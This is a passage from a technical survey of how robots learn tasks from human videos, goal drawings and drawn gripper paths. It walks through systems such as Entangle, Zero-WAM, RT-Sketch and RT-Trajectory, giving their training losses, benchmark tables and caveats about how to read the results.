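Accurate hand positions mattered too. When software estimated them from the head camera alone, as it would have to for most internet video, the hand points were off by 19 cm on average and success fell to 24.7%. The cameras also had to show objects at a similar size. In a test with a spatula, a badly mismatched view eliminated the benefit.

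On five of the six tasks, the policies trained only on robot data reached the object and then missed by a few centimetres. Adding the human videos corrected many of these errors, which suggests that the policies learned something about movement from the videos as well as appearance. The evidence for pouring was inconclusive. The videos showed ordinary cooking rather than the six test tasks, so the robot still got its goals from the robot demonstrations.

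## One human video given to a robot as its instruction

The videos in the previous section changed the robot's network during training. After training, a robot can also follow a single video of a person doing a task, with no other instruction. The task was not in its training data, and the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term from language models, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input.

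Since the weights no longer change, the network must already have learned how to follow a video. Several systems from the second half of 2026 attempt this. They differ mainly in how closely the human videos in their training data match the robot's movements, which affects what the robot copies.

### Predicting frames and actions together

A human video contains no robot actions, but it does show how the scene should change. A world-action model uses this by predicting the robot's next camera frames together with its next actions. If I is the robot's current camera image and H is the human video, the model learns the probability

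p(V, A | I, H)

where V is the next few seconds of the robot's own camera footage and A is the robot's actions over the same period. The robot carries out some of these actions, takes a new image and predicts again. Such models usually start from a video generator, which has already learned from a great deal of footage how objects move when someone pushes or drops them.

*Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two predictions. One part of the network receives the human video and generates footage of the robot doing the next part of the task. A second part, like the inverse dynamics models that label software tutorials, works out which actions would produce that footage. It never receives the human video, so the generated footage must contain everything it needs.

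### Robot recordings turned into human videos

Training such a model requires human videos paired with robot actions. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 21,300 pairs for *Entangle*, starting from robot recordings. For 5,300 of them, people watched a recording and re-enacted it in the same workspace, matching the robot's timing and avoiding finger movements that a two-jawed gripper can't make.

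Software produced the other 16,000 human videos. An image editor replaced the robot's arms with human hands in a few frames. A video generator then used these frames and the complete robot clip to produce footage of human hands making the same movements. A vision-language model compared each result with the original clip and rejected results in which, for example, part of the robot was still visible or the hands moved a different object.

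In both kinds of pair, the human and robot videos show the same objects in the same layout from the same viewpoint, and each event happens at the same time in both videos. If the robot closes its gripper on a cup after three seconds, the human hand closes on the cup after three seconds too. The robot's recorded actions can therefore serve as labels for the human video.

The human and robot videos in Zero-WAM's 74,200 pairs match much more loosely. A vision-language model described the task in each robot recording, an image editor turned the first frame into a scene with a person, and a video generator produced the rest from a written prompt. The person may therefore take a different path at a different speed, often with other objects in another room. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (2026) describes a similar approach where the two videos need not share objects,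 viewpoint or layout. Loose pairs expose the network to more variety, but they don't show which moment of the human video corresponds to the robot's next action.

### The video as a task label

Suppose a cup stands behind some obstacles, with openings on the left and right, and the video shows a hand reaching through the left one. During training, a network can do quite well by recognising the task as "fetch the cup" and then using any route it has learned. It then uses the video only to identify the task, not to choose the route. Often it doesn't need the video for that either, because the robot's camera image of a cup behind obstacles already suggests the task.

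This shortcut is easy to overlook because it works on familiar tasks, but it fails on a new task because the network has learned no behaviour to go with the label.

Xiang and colleagues discourage the shortcut with an extra training loss that compares different executions of the same task:

L = −log [ exp(−d(Â, A₁)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−d(Â, Aⱼ)/τ) ]

Here Â stands for the network's predicted actions and A₁ for the actions that belong to this video. The sum covers A₁ and the other executions of the same task in the training batch. The function d is the mean squared distance between two sets of actions, and τ is a constant set to 0.1.

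Suppose, using invented numbers, that the batch contains one execution through each opening and the distance between them is 0.4. A prediction that exactly follows the route in the video has a loss of about 0.02. One that follows the other route has a loss of about 4, even though it also fetches the cup. A prediction halfway between the two is 0.1 from each and has a loss of 0.69. A network that is uncertain about the route tends to predict this average, which here runs straight into the obstacle.

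### Six unseen tasks scored out of 100

Xiang and colleagues tested Entangle on a two-armed robot with six tasks that were not in its training data, running each task ten times. They also trained one version without the extra loss and another without matched pairs. In the latter, each human video came from a different execution of the same task, so it was useful for little more than identifying the task.

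| Task | Full system | Without the extra loss | Without matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three cubes in a given order | 92 | 89 | 76 |
| Tracing four letters with a computer mouse and clicking five times | 96 | 53 | 26 |
| Folding and wringing a towel | 76 | 83 | 7 |
| Moving objects to unusual places, such as a pen into a dustpan | 91 | 79 | 35 |
| Sweeping a block into a dustpan with a cup | 84 | 64 | 66 |
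| Fetching a cup through the left opening | 62 | 20 | 38 |
| Average | 83.5 | 64.7 | 41.3 |

Matched pairs mattered most for the towel and mouse tasks, where a label such as "wring the towel" leaves out nearly everything the robot has to do. The extra loss helped most with the mouse and obstacle tasks, but the towel score was higher without it.

Two other design choices raised the average. The network trained on stretches of video of three different lengths, and the average fell to 62.7 when it trained only on short ones. The robot also replanned early when its predicted actions depended only weakly on the human video, and the average fell to 61.3 without this.

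Each trial starts at 100 points and loses some for each mistake, so the score of 83.5 is not a success rate. The robot loses only 10 points for stacking the cubes in the wrong order, so it could have done that in eight of its ten trials and still averaged 92. It also loses only 10 for leaving the block outside the dustpan. A sweeping trial that makes any progress can't score below 50, which makes the score of 66 without matched pairs less impressive than it looks. The differences between versions are more informative than the scores.

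The simulated tests used plain success rates. After further training on 43 simulated tasks, Entangle attempted seven others 300 times each, with one generated human video per task and no text. Xiang and colleagues also trained a version without human videos, which had to infer the task from the scene.

| Simulated task | Zero-WAM | Entangle without video | Entangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object onto scale | 24.7% | 25.3% | 46.0% |
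| Seal onto target | 47.0% | 56.3% | 91.7% |
| Open microwave | 59.0% | 19.7% | 27.3% |
| Stapler onto pad | 69.1% | 57.7% | 86.7% |
| Bread into basket | 35.0% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| Cup onto coaster | 84.9% | 69.3% | 74.3% |
| Stack three blocks | 9.0% | 2.3% | 70.3% |
| Average | 47.0% | 46.2% | 69.5% |

Without an instruction, the robot did about as well on average as Zero-WAM did with a video, because the objects in most tasks suggest what to do with them. Given bread and a basket, for example, there is little to do except put the bread in the basket. These tasks are therefore a weak test of whether a robot can take its goal from a video. The exception is stacking, where the video made the largest difference. The blocks have to go red, green, blue from the bottom up, and nothing in the scene indicates this order.

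### A banana instead of a brush

In another demonstration, the video showed a person using a brush to sweep a plastic block into a dustpan. Given a banana, a wooden block and a cardboard box, the robot used the banana to sweep the block into the box. This is surprising because the human and the robot had used the same objects in every training pair. Xiang and colleagues give only this single example, without a success rate.

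It isn't clear what goal the robot inferred. It may have been to get the block into the box, to sweep a small object with a long one, or to move its gripper roughly as the hand had moved, adjusting for the objects in front of it. Getting the block into the box can't have been the whole goal, because the robot could have picked the block up, which is easier than sweeping it with a banana.

Another demonstration suggests that the movement matters a great deal. The video showed a person passing a pen from the right hand to the left and putting it in a holder, but the robot's table was empty. The robot closed its right gripper on nothing, brought the two grippers together, opened the right one, and then opened the left one where the holder would have been. This is evidence that the robot follows the video, as Xiang and colleagues say, but a robot whose goal was to get a pen into a holder would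 have had nothing to do at an empty table.

This is partly because the network gets the video through a 2.4-second window. While the robot is reaching for the banana, the window shows a hand reaching for a brush, and the frames in which the block enters the dustpan come later. The window then moves forward by the duration of the robot's actions, whether or not they worked. The network therefore has no image of the finished result to aim for until the robot has nearly finished.

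This is close to comparing actions over many short stages in Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's error measure. But the robot does more than replay a movement. It adjusted its grasp when the pens on its table pointed in a different direction from those in the video.

A video doesn't show which of its details matter, a problem that Li, Han and colleagues (2026) call prompt ambiguity in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*. They resolved it by defining which details count. Their robot should follow the type of action, the choice of object, the order of steps and the part of the object that the hand grips, such as a mug's handle, but ignore exact positions, speed, grasp angles and lighting. Under these rules, the route to a cup would probably be irrelevant, whereas Entangle's obstacle test deducts 30 points for taking the wrong route. Both choices are reasonable, but a user who films a task can't know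 which one the designers made.

Li and colleagues built their rules into the training data, partly by using scenes where several tasks were possible, so the robot could not infer the goal from the scene alone. On seven new simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 66% of the time with a video and 26% without one. The demonstrator in these videos was another simulated robot, which avoids most of the correspondence problem.

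Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested substitutions like the banana more systematically. Their benchmark gives the robot the same scene as in the video, then a rearranged one, then different objects of the same kind, and finally objects with a different function. In one example of the last case, the person fills a cup from a teapot, but the robot has only a water tap. Nine models performed about equally well on the first three kinds of scene but did far worse when the objects' function changed. On unseen tasks, all nine succeeded less than 13% of the time without further training. Entangle came out later and wasn't tested, but these results are a reason not to expect the banana to work every time.

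### Other ways to make the network use the video

Zero-WAM addresses a related shortcut. A network can often predict the robot's next movement just by continuing the last one, since an arm moving toward a cup will probably keep moving toward it. Zero-WAM adds small modules that predict footage from further ahead, where continuing the last movement is less useful. These modules don't receive the human video and instead use the main network's internal representation, so the main network has to store information from the video there.

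With this addition, average success on the seven simulated tasks rose from 28.6% to 47.0%. But a version trained with text instead of human videos reached 39.4%, so a large part of Zero-WAM's advantage over older models came from its varied robot data. Without the added modules, the human-video version did worse than the text version.

Zero-WAM also performed new variations of three kinds of task on a physical robot. Over 30 trials of each, it succeeded 53.3% of the time at putting an object in a container, 33.3% at moving three objects in a given order and 16.7% at inserting two table legs. An older model given detailed written instructions had success rates of 43.3%, 10.0% and 0%. The video seems to have helped most with the order of the objects, though the two models also had different training.

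The first stage of training WATCH uses no robot recordings. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict one person's movements and camera footage from a video of another person doing the same task. The two people are usually in different rooms, so copying the first video's appearance doesn't help. The network must then train on a small set of robot demonstrations before it can control a robot.

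On a simulated humanoid, this first stage raised average success from 40.9% to 68.3% with one video model and from 59.8% to 77.7% with another. WATCH pairs videos of people doing the same task with similar movements. When Park and colleagues instead paired videos at random within each task, success was 38.8%, slightly worse than without the first stage. This is good evidence that paired videos need to share more than a task label.

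They also ran ten trials per task on a physical humanoid. With WATCH, the robot copied a person who used the other hand in nine of the ten trials, compared with three without the first stage. It picked up a new toy in four trials with WATCH and in none without the first stage.

JEPA-ICL addresses the problem of finding the right place in the video. Entangle moves through the video by the clock, so a robot that falls behind may receive the wrong part. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-ICL*, look for the frame where the person has the same amount of work left. Their network predicts the state of the scene at four points in the current step:

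nₖ = t + (k/4)(e − t), for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

where t is the current time and e is the time at which the step will end. If the step has eight seconds left, the points are two, four, six and eight seconds ahead. The network forms the same kind of prediction for each frame of the human video, and the robot uses the part of the video around the closest match. A slow robot and a fast person can therefore have similar predictions at the same stage of the task.

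On five familiar tasks from the Imitator Game, JEPA-ICL succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for Zero-WAM. Without the human video, JEPA-ICL succeeded 72% of the time. It succeeded 74% of the time when the matching frame was found by visual similarity, and 68% when the frames were shuffled, which is worse than having no video. Dai and colleagues first trained the network on ten robot demonstrations of each unseen task, so the results on those tasks don't show that it can learn a task from a video alone.

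The matching can also fail when a task repeats a step. In one test, after the robot had started on the second of two objects, the system went back to the part of the video about the first.

### Copying the relations between objects

Dex-One2Many makes the goal explicit. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dex-One2Many*, have a vision-language model turn a single human video into a list of relations and the order in which they must hold. For a video of someone sweeping a toy cat into a dustpan, the list is roughly:

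1. The hand is holding the brush.
2. The brush is touching the cat.
3. The cat is inside the dustpan.

The list leaves out the path of the person's hand, their grip and the positions of the objects. A robot hand then learns the task by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which rewards progress toward the next relation. This training changes the policy's weights, and each new video requires another round.

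Lee and colleagues compared Dex-One2Many with two methods that reproduce the movement of the hand or the objects in the video. When the objects started and finished where they had in the video, the three methods did similarly well on several tasks. With new positions, Dex-One2Many succeeded in 60% to 85% of trials on a physical robot, depending on the task, and the other two never exceeded 15%. It also worked with four combinations of robot arm and hand in simulation, with an average success rate of at least 94.6% on each. Different hands learned different grips. This is a practical answer to the correspondence problem, because the robot never has to find an equivalent of the person's grip.

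The drawback is that the list omits anything its vocabulary can't express. Its terms for holding, touching and being inside are enough to describe sweeping, but would not be enough for tracing letters with a mouse, where the movement is the goal, or for fetching a cup through the left opening.

This method also brings back the reward function. The video determines which relations to reward, but people wrote the formula for each type of relation in advance. When Lee and colleagues removed the rewards for partial progress, the robot never learned to sweep, just as Popov and colleagues' arm never learned to stack bricks from the final reward alone. Training used 49,152 simulated copies of the task in parallel. With half as many, success stayed below 25% after the same number of updates.

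### GPT-6 Astra with a human video

The systems above all have networks trained for robot control. *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, September 2026) instead used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The model received selected frames from a human video, a written instruction and the robot's current camera images. It output a target position for the gripper, and ordinary control software calculated how to move the joints.

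| Task | Successes with video | Successes without video | Average time with video | Average time without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a red towel | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.9 min | 24.6 min |
| Pick up a notebook | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 16.1 min | 24.6 min |

Each condition had only three trials. If the video made no difference and two of the six towel trials succeeded, there would be a one in five chance that both successes were in trials with the video. The chance of this for both objects is one in 25, so the results are encouraging but far from conclusive.

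The written instruction named the object to pick up, with or without the video. The video showed how to pick it up, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the person's grasp helped the model choose a strategy.

Other evidence is less favourable. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a single demonstration gave no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly. Xiang and colleagues tested another system based on GPT-6 Astra on their seven simulated tasks. It succeeded 32.4% of the time and never stacked the three blocks, though they counted only first attempts and the system normally retries after a failure.

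The robot was also slow, taking an average of 77 decisions to pick up a towel even with the video. Its two arms collided repeatedly during the trials, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the existing safeguards are not enough for it to work unsupervised.

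## Drawings of the finished scene

To film a task, a person has to do it first, or at least act it out. A drawing avoids this, since a person can draw a cup on a table while the cup is still in the cupboard. But the robot has to compare a few black lines with the image from its camera and work out what needs to move.

### Scoring a scene against a picture

Cui and colleagues tested whether ordinary vision networks could make this comparison without any training on the robot's tasks. They used networks such as CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images usually get similar lists. If ψ(X) is the embedding of image X, the simplest score compares the robot's current image Xₜ with the goal picture G:

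score = sim( ψ(Xₜ), ψ(G) )

Here sim can be the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A pencil drawing differs from a camera image in many ways that have nothing to do with the task. Cui and colleagues therefore also tried comparing changes:

score = sim( ψ(Xₜ) − ψ(X₀), ψ(G) − ψ(G₀) )

X₀ is the robot's image at the start, and G₀ is a picture of the starting situation, such as a closed microwave.

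Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for the look of the robot's kitchen, the look of a pencil drawing and how far the microwave is open. The robot's image might be (4, 0, 0) at the start and (4, 0, 1) once the microwave is open, while the drawings of the closed and open microwave are (0, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 1). The simple score for the open microwave is then 1/17, or about 0.06, even though the robot has reached the goal. Subtracting each starting embedding from the matching final one removes the look of the kitchen and the pencil. Both differences are (0, 0, 1), so the score is 1, but the user has to supply two pictures.

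With pictures as goals, the version that compares changes worked best. To test it, the team used recorded images of a simulated arm that turned knobs and opened doors in a kitchen, with varying success. They ranked the images by score and checked how many of the top 25 showed the finished task. These are the results for CLIP:

| Goal | Recordings of one task | Recordings of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
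| Picture of the same scene | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Pictures from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Hand drawings | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Written phrase | 9.8% | 0% |

Choosing images at random would have given 11.4% in the column for one task, so the drawings contained useful information but the phrases apparently did not. Results for drawings varied widely around their average, from 0% for one door to 98% for another.

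The team also used the scores as a reward, with internet pictures as goals. A policy trained on recorded attempts and these scores reached 90.8% of an expert's performance, compared with 80.7% for behaviour cloning on the same recordings. Later work on learned reward models developed this idea much further.

The robot's arm could disturb the method's score by blocking the camera's view. The score also worked only for tasks that change how something looks, not for tasks that depend on location. It could help distinguish an open microwave from a closed one, but not a cup at the left edge of a table from one at the right edge. People use drawings to show this kind of detail.

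### Drawings for 80,000 recorded episodes

In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) wanted a robot to rearrange objects on a counter to match a drawing. Reinforcement learning would have required a reward for matching the drawing, which they considered hard to define. For example, a formula that compares pixels might penalise a wobbly line as much as a misplaced can. They thought even image-similarity measures such as CLIP's were too brittle for judging the finished attempts. They therefore chose imitation learning, which required drawings paired with robot actions.

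Google had already collected the robot actions by teleoperation for RT-1, a policy that follows written instructions. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* that RT-1 was trained on 130,000 episodes covering 700 tasks, and they consider it the first model of its type to combine such a broad range. Sundaresan and colleagues used about 80,000 episodes.

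Each of the 80,000 episodes came with a written instruction but no drawing of the goal, and drawing them all by hand was impractical. Instead, the team took the last camera image from 500 random episodes and traced the tabletop, the drawers and the relevant objects in black lines, leaving out the robot's arm. They then used these drawings to train a network to convert camera images into line drawings.

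Five hundred examples is very little for such a network, so the team started with one that had already learned from 1,000 internet photographs, each with five outline drawings by different people. One part of the network produces a drawing, and another part learns to tell generated drawings from human ones. The training loss for an image with L human drawings is

loss = (λ/L) · Σₖ GAN(k) + minₖ | D − Dₖ |

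D is the generated drawing and Dₖ is the kth human one. GAN(k) measures how easily the second part can tell D from Dₖ, and λ is a weight. The last term counts only the human drawing closest to D. Two people can outline the same chair differently and both be right, so the network shouldn't be penalized for resembling just one of them.

The finished network then drew a goal for every recorded episode. It took the last camera image, in which the can was already next to the apple, and turned it into a drawing that replaced the written instruction. This is called hindsight relabelling, because the program treats whatever the robot ended up achieving as the goal it had from the start. The policy π then trained by behaviour cloning, which makes the following sum as large as possible:

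Σ log π( aₜ | g, o₁, …, oₜ )

Here aₜ is the recorded action at time t, g is the drawing, and o₁ to oₜ are the camera images so far. The network receives only the latest six camera images. The team removed the parts of RT-1 that process text and fed in the drawing alongside the camera images. The network still outputs seven numbers for the arm and gripper, three for the wheeled base, and one that selects between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping.

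To prepare the policy for different styles, the team also used coloured drawings, automatically detected edges and the original photographs as goals during training. They had considered the reverse, turning the user's drawing into a realistic picture for a policy trained on photographs, but decided against it because image generators tended to add things that weren't in the drawing.

Hindsight relabelling also determines how the robot interprets a drawing. Each training drawing shows objects where they were at the end of the episode, so the policy learns to take positions literally, including those the person didn't mean to specify.

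### Six skills on a kitchen counter

The team compared RT-Sketch with RT-1, which received a written instruction, and with a policy identical to RT-Sketch except that it trained on goal photographs. A physical robot tried six skills in 15 scenarios each. Sixty-two people who didn't know the system watched videos of the attempts and rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot achieved the goal and how well it positioned the objects.

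The team also measured how far, in pixels, the moved objects were from their positions in a reference photograph. They used the frame that looked closest to the goal, so a robot that arranged the objects correctly and then knocked them over could still score well.

| Test | Written instruction | Drawing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| Take an object from a drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 |
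| Open a drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 |
| Knock an object over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 |
| Place an object upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 |
| Move one object near another, with clutter | – | 4.78 | 7.95 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.03 | 4.45 | – |

Drawings and photographs led to similar errors on the six basic skills, and most of the differences were small compared with the variation between attempts. Ratings were also similar for five of the six skills.

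When the counter was cluttered, the robot did much worse with photographs than with drawings. The team repeated the 15 scenarios for moving one object near another, with five to nine extra objects on the counter. The average error was 7.95 pixels with photographs and 4.78 with drawings. The policy that used photographs also retried excessively in 67% of attempts, picking objects up and putting them down again to try to match the picture exactly, compared with 13% for drawings. In one trial, the robot was supposed to move a blue bag of chips but picked up a blue Pepsi can.

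This is good evidence that leaving things out of the goal can help. But the team seems to have added the clutter after taking the goal photographs, so the photographs would have shown a tidier counter than the one the robot faced. A new photograph that included the clutter might have worked better, although even without clutter, the photograph policy retried excessively in up to 40% of attempts.

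In the test of ambiguous language, some instructions mentioned an orange when several were on the counter. Others used phrases such as "move left apple near orange" or asked the robot to "complete the rainbow". RT-1's average error was 8.03 pixels, compared with 4.45 for RT-Sketch.

The comparison is a little unfair to language, because a person would have no trouble with "left apple". RT-1 failed because its training instructions didn't include such phrases. A newer model that understands language better would probably do better, but it still couldn't tell which of three identical oranges the user meant if the instruction didn't specify one.

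### Cans in the right place, lying down

When the task was to place a can or bottle upright, RT-Sketch usually moved it to the right place but left it on its side. RT-1 stood the can up, but without regard to its position in the goal picture.

The pixel measurements don't show this failure because they use only the centre of each object and ignore its orientation. RT-Sketch had a smaller error than RT-1 on this skill (5.08 against 7.84). The human raters noticed the problem and gave RT-Sketch low marks for achieving the goal.

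The policy that used photographs failed in the same way, so the drawings' lack of detail can't be the whole explanation. The word "upright" draws attention to the can's orientation, which is one visual detail among many in a picture. A drawing can therefore show the required result clearly without getting the robot to produce it. Adding the word "upright" to the drawing might help, and Sundaresan and colleagues suggest combining drawings with language in future work.

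### Traced and free-hand drawings

For most of these results, one person drew the test goals on a tablet by tracing a semi-transparent photograph of the finished scene. The team also ran five trials for each of two skills with free-hand drawings, which the same person made on a blank canvas next to the photograph.

Ratings fell from nearly 7 for traced drawings to around 4 for free-hand ones. When the robot had to move one object near another, the average error rose from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels. The free-hand error was larger than RT-1's 5.43 pixels with a written instruction for the same skill, though the number of trials differed. In one free-hand trial, the robot opened the wrong drawer because the perspective and scale of the drawing were off. Adding colour to a traced drawing didn't improve the ratings.

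To trace the finished scene, someone first has to photograph it, which usually means doing the task. Drawings were supposed to avoid this problem. Sundaresan and colleagues point out that a user could instead draw over the robot's current camera image. That would help with the table and everything else that stays in place, but the user would still have to draw the moved objects free-hand. In a test with 30 drawings by six other people, the robot followed them about as well as the originals. But these people had also traced photographs of the finished scene, so the test doesn't show how well drawing over the current image would work.

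Sundaresan and colleagues are explicit about what they assume:

- The drawing shows the edges of the table, any drawer handles and the objects that matter, all clearly enough to recognise.
- It has at least black outlines, while colour is optional.
- Its lines don't have to match the camera image exactly.
- It can leave out irrelevant objects, but can't add anything that wouldn't be in a photograph of the scene, such as scribbles or written notes.

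The last condition excludes many things people naturally put in a drawing, such as an arrow from the cup to the table or the word "here". The free-hand results also suggest that the lines have to match the camera image more closely than the list implies.

When the match fails, the robot's actions may still look purposeful. A fairly common mistake was to move the wrong object to the right place, such as putting an orange next to the green can when the drawing showed something else there. The team suspects this happened because the drawing network sometimes added false details, which trained the policy to match drawn objects to real ones that resembled them poorly.

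### Why the two studies disagree about photographs

Cui and colleagues found that pictures of the robot's own scene worked far better than drawings, while Sundaresan and colleagues found that drawings worked as well or better. According to *RT-Sketch*, the results differ because Cui and colleagues never trained a policy on drawings. CLIP had to relate a drawing to a camera image using only what it had learned from the internet, whereas RT-Sketch was trained on tens of thousands of generated drawings.

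That is probably a large part of the reason, but the drawings were also different. Cui and colleagues took theirs from a general collection, so a drawing of a microwave, for example, could show any microwave. The RT-Sketch drawings showed the robot's own counter from its own camera's viewpoint. In this respect they were closer to Cui and colleagues' same-scene pictures than to their drawings.

The tests also differed in that Cui and colleagues ranked recorded images, while RT-Sketch had to move real objects. In RT-Sketch's tests, drawings clearly beat photographs only in cluttered scenes. The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that a drawing can replace a photograph if the robot has trained on similar drawings and the drawing matches the robot's view of the scene.

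### Drawings of buildings

In the last two years, some researchers have kept using drawings of a finished result, but in ways that don't require accurate lines. In *Stack It Up!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had people draw a building from the front and worked out how a robot could build it from blocks. A drawing of a bridge might show two crooked pillars of different heights with a slab floating slightly above them.

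The program discards the exact positions and keeps only relations, such as one pillar being to the left of another. It has rules for 24 geometric relations, 13 of which can be read from the front, and for 10 stable patterns such as a slab on two pillars. Each relation has its own small diffusion model, a type of network that starts with random positions and gradually corrects them. To satisfy all the relations at once, the program adds up their corrections:

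new positions = old positions − A · Σᵣ εᵣ(old positions) + B · noise

εᵣ is the model's correction for relation r, and A and B set the size of each step. A simulator then checks whether the structure stands. If it doesn't, the program adds blocks behind or inside it, where a front view wouldn't show them, and tries again.

Xu and colleagues tested 30 drawings of landmarks and houses in simulation. For buildings that needed hidden supports, 94.5% of the blocks stayed in place, compared with 69.8% when their program couldn't add any. The buildings satisfied 79.9% of the relations in the drawings. A vision-language model that described each drawing in words and then placed the blocks from its description satisfied only 30.2%. This shows that a description can lose much of a layout, although the measure favours their program, which works by satisfying these same relations.

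Unlike RT-Sketch, the program doesn't rely on the exact positions of the blocks in the drawing. A pillar can be drawn slightly too far to the left as long as it is on the correct side of its neighbour, so the person doesn't need to draw well. However, the person has to label the type of each block, and the program needs the exact sizes of the available blocks.

### Pictures of objects and edited photographs

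A user can also draw the object they mean and give the rest of the instruction in words. In *Interleave-VLA*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) adapted existing robot models to accept instructions such as "Place [picture] into [picture]". They made the training data by cutting pictures of the named objects out of 210,000 recorded episodes and inserting them into the instructions.

The pictures could then be hand drawings, even though the training data contained none. Across 12 test pictures, which included drawings, internet photographs and cropped camera images, the robot chose the right object at least 86% of the time and completed the task 49% to 81% of the time. A drawing of this kind only has to resemble the object, so it doesn't need the right perspective or position. But it doesn't show where on the table the object should go.

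People who can't draw may prefer to edit a photograph. With *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025), the user sees the robot's camera image and drags the objects to where they should be. This produces a picture of the finished scene without anyone having to do the task or draw. In a study with ten participants and four simulated kitchen tasks, giving instructions this way took 64.8% less time than typing them.

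Dragging an orange onto a bowl doesn't show whether the orange should go inside, so the program adds a caption such as "Move the orange from the counter into the bowl", which the user can correct. The system must first identify all the objects in the kitchen, and it needs a list of the states each cupboard or drawer can be in.

### Current models and visual goals

Most robot models still work much better with written instructions than with visual ones. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models in a simulator. The text told the robot only to follow a visual cue, which was added to the camera image and showed the task. The eight kinds of cue included pictures and "ghosts", which superimposed the future state on the scene. The models completed 0% to 61% of the tasks with these cues and 96% to 99% with normal written instructions. The best result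 was 57% for pictures and 60% for ghosts.

Even these figures may overstate how well the models read the cues. Without any text, they completed 32% to 60% of the tasks. OpenVLA-OFT completed 60% without text but none when the instruction was to follow the cue. It also answered almost none of the sets of questions about the cues correctly. It may have recognised familiar scenes and repeated the tasks it had learned there.

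In other systems, a model generates the goal pictures. The robot model in *π0.7* (2026) receives generated pictures of how the scene should look a little later, which often make the objective clearer than the written instruction. In *WorldSketch* (2026), a vision-language model draws a minimal sketch of the task and corrects it after comparing it with the camera images.

A generated goal image doesn't have to look realistic to be useful. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies with goal images from several generators. Robots succeeded more often with generators that showed the right object in the right final state. The rank correlation was about 0.9, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. The correlation between photorealism and success was about 0. This fits the finding that colour didn't improve the ratings for RT-Sketch.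 However, the tests used simulators and realistic-looking images, so they don't show that the same policies could follow a line drawing.

If a model generates the picture, the user doesn't have to draw it, but the model fills in the details that the instruction left open, such as where on the table a cup should go. The system could show the user the picture before the robot starts and let them drag the cup somewhere else.

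## Drawings of a path or an area

A person can draw on an image of the room to show where the robot should move or which area it should cover. A drawing of the finished scene is little use for a task such as mopping, because a line drawing of a clean floor looks the same as one of a dirty floor. It also doesn't show what route to take, which matters if the robot has to move a cup to a table and a vase is in the way.

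### Recorded paths as training labels

RT-Trajectory (Gu et al., 2023) is a policy that takes a drawn path instead of a written instruction. The phrase "fold the towel" is unfamiliar to a policy trained on instructions about moving cans, even if the arm movement is much like one it has learned. Drawing both movements as lines makes the similarity easy to see.

As with RT-Sketch, the training drawings came from existing robot recordings, but this time a short calculation could produce them. The robot had logged the 3D position of its gripper at every step, and a program projected these positions into the camera image. In the simplest model of a camera, a point that is X to the right of the line of sight, Y below it and Z in front of the camera appears at

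u = f · X/Z,  v = f · Y/Z

where f is the focal length. Connecting the points on a blank image gives the path. The program then adds three kinds of information:

- The amount of red shows time, as the fraction of the episode that has passed. This gives the line a direction and also indicates speed.
- The amount of green shows height, scaled from 0 at the lowest level to 1 at the highest.
- A green circle marks where the gripper closes on an object, and a blue circle marks where it opens.

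The program finds the grasps by comparing the fingers' commanded position with their measured position. If the fingers stop short while closing, something is probably between them.

The team trained one version on flat paths, with time and circles but no height, and another on paths that included height. Both used the RT-1 network and learned by behaviour cloning, as RT-Sketch did, but they were given the path image instead of a drawing of the finished scene.

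### Seven unseen skills

Gu and colleagues tested both versions on seven skills missing from the training data, using paths that people drew with a mouse. They compared the two versions with RT-1, with RT-2 (a language-driven policy that had also trained on questions about internet images) and with a policy given a photograph of the goal.

| Skill | Flat path | Path with height | RT-1 | RT-2 | Goal photograph |
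|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a container | 75% | 75% | 0% | 33% | 8% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 67% | 100% | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Restock a drawer | 92% | 67% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Fold a towel | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push a swivel chair | 0% | 70% | 17% | 0% | 50% |
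| Overall | 50% | 67% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 26% |

The drawn paths did much better overall, but they had an advantage. For each scene, the team tried different drawings on a separate copy of the height version and kept the first one that worked. The policies in the table were trained in the same way as that copy, or a similar way, but with different random seeds, so they received drawings that had often already succeeded. The team doesn't describe a similar search for better wording to give RT-1 and RT-2.

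The goal photographs were the last frames of these trial runs, so if every drawing for a scene had failed, the photograph would have shown the result of a failed attempt.

The towel result is still good evidence for the main idea. Both versions of RT-Trajectory folded the towel in three of four scenes, while neither language-driven policy ever did. The swivel chair shows why the circles are useful. The path for pushing it closely resembled training paths for moving one object near another, but it had no circle at the point of contact, and the height version correctly kept its gripper open.

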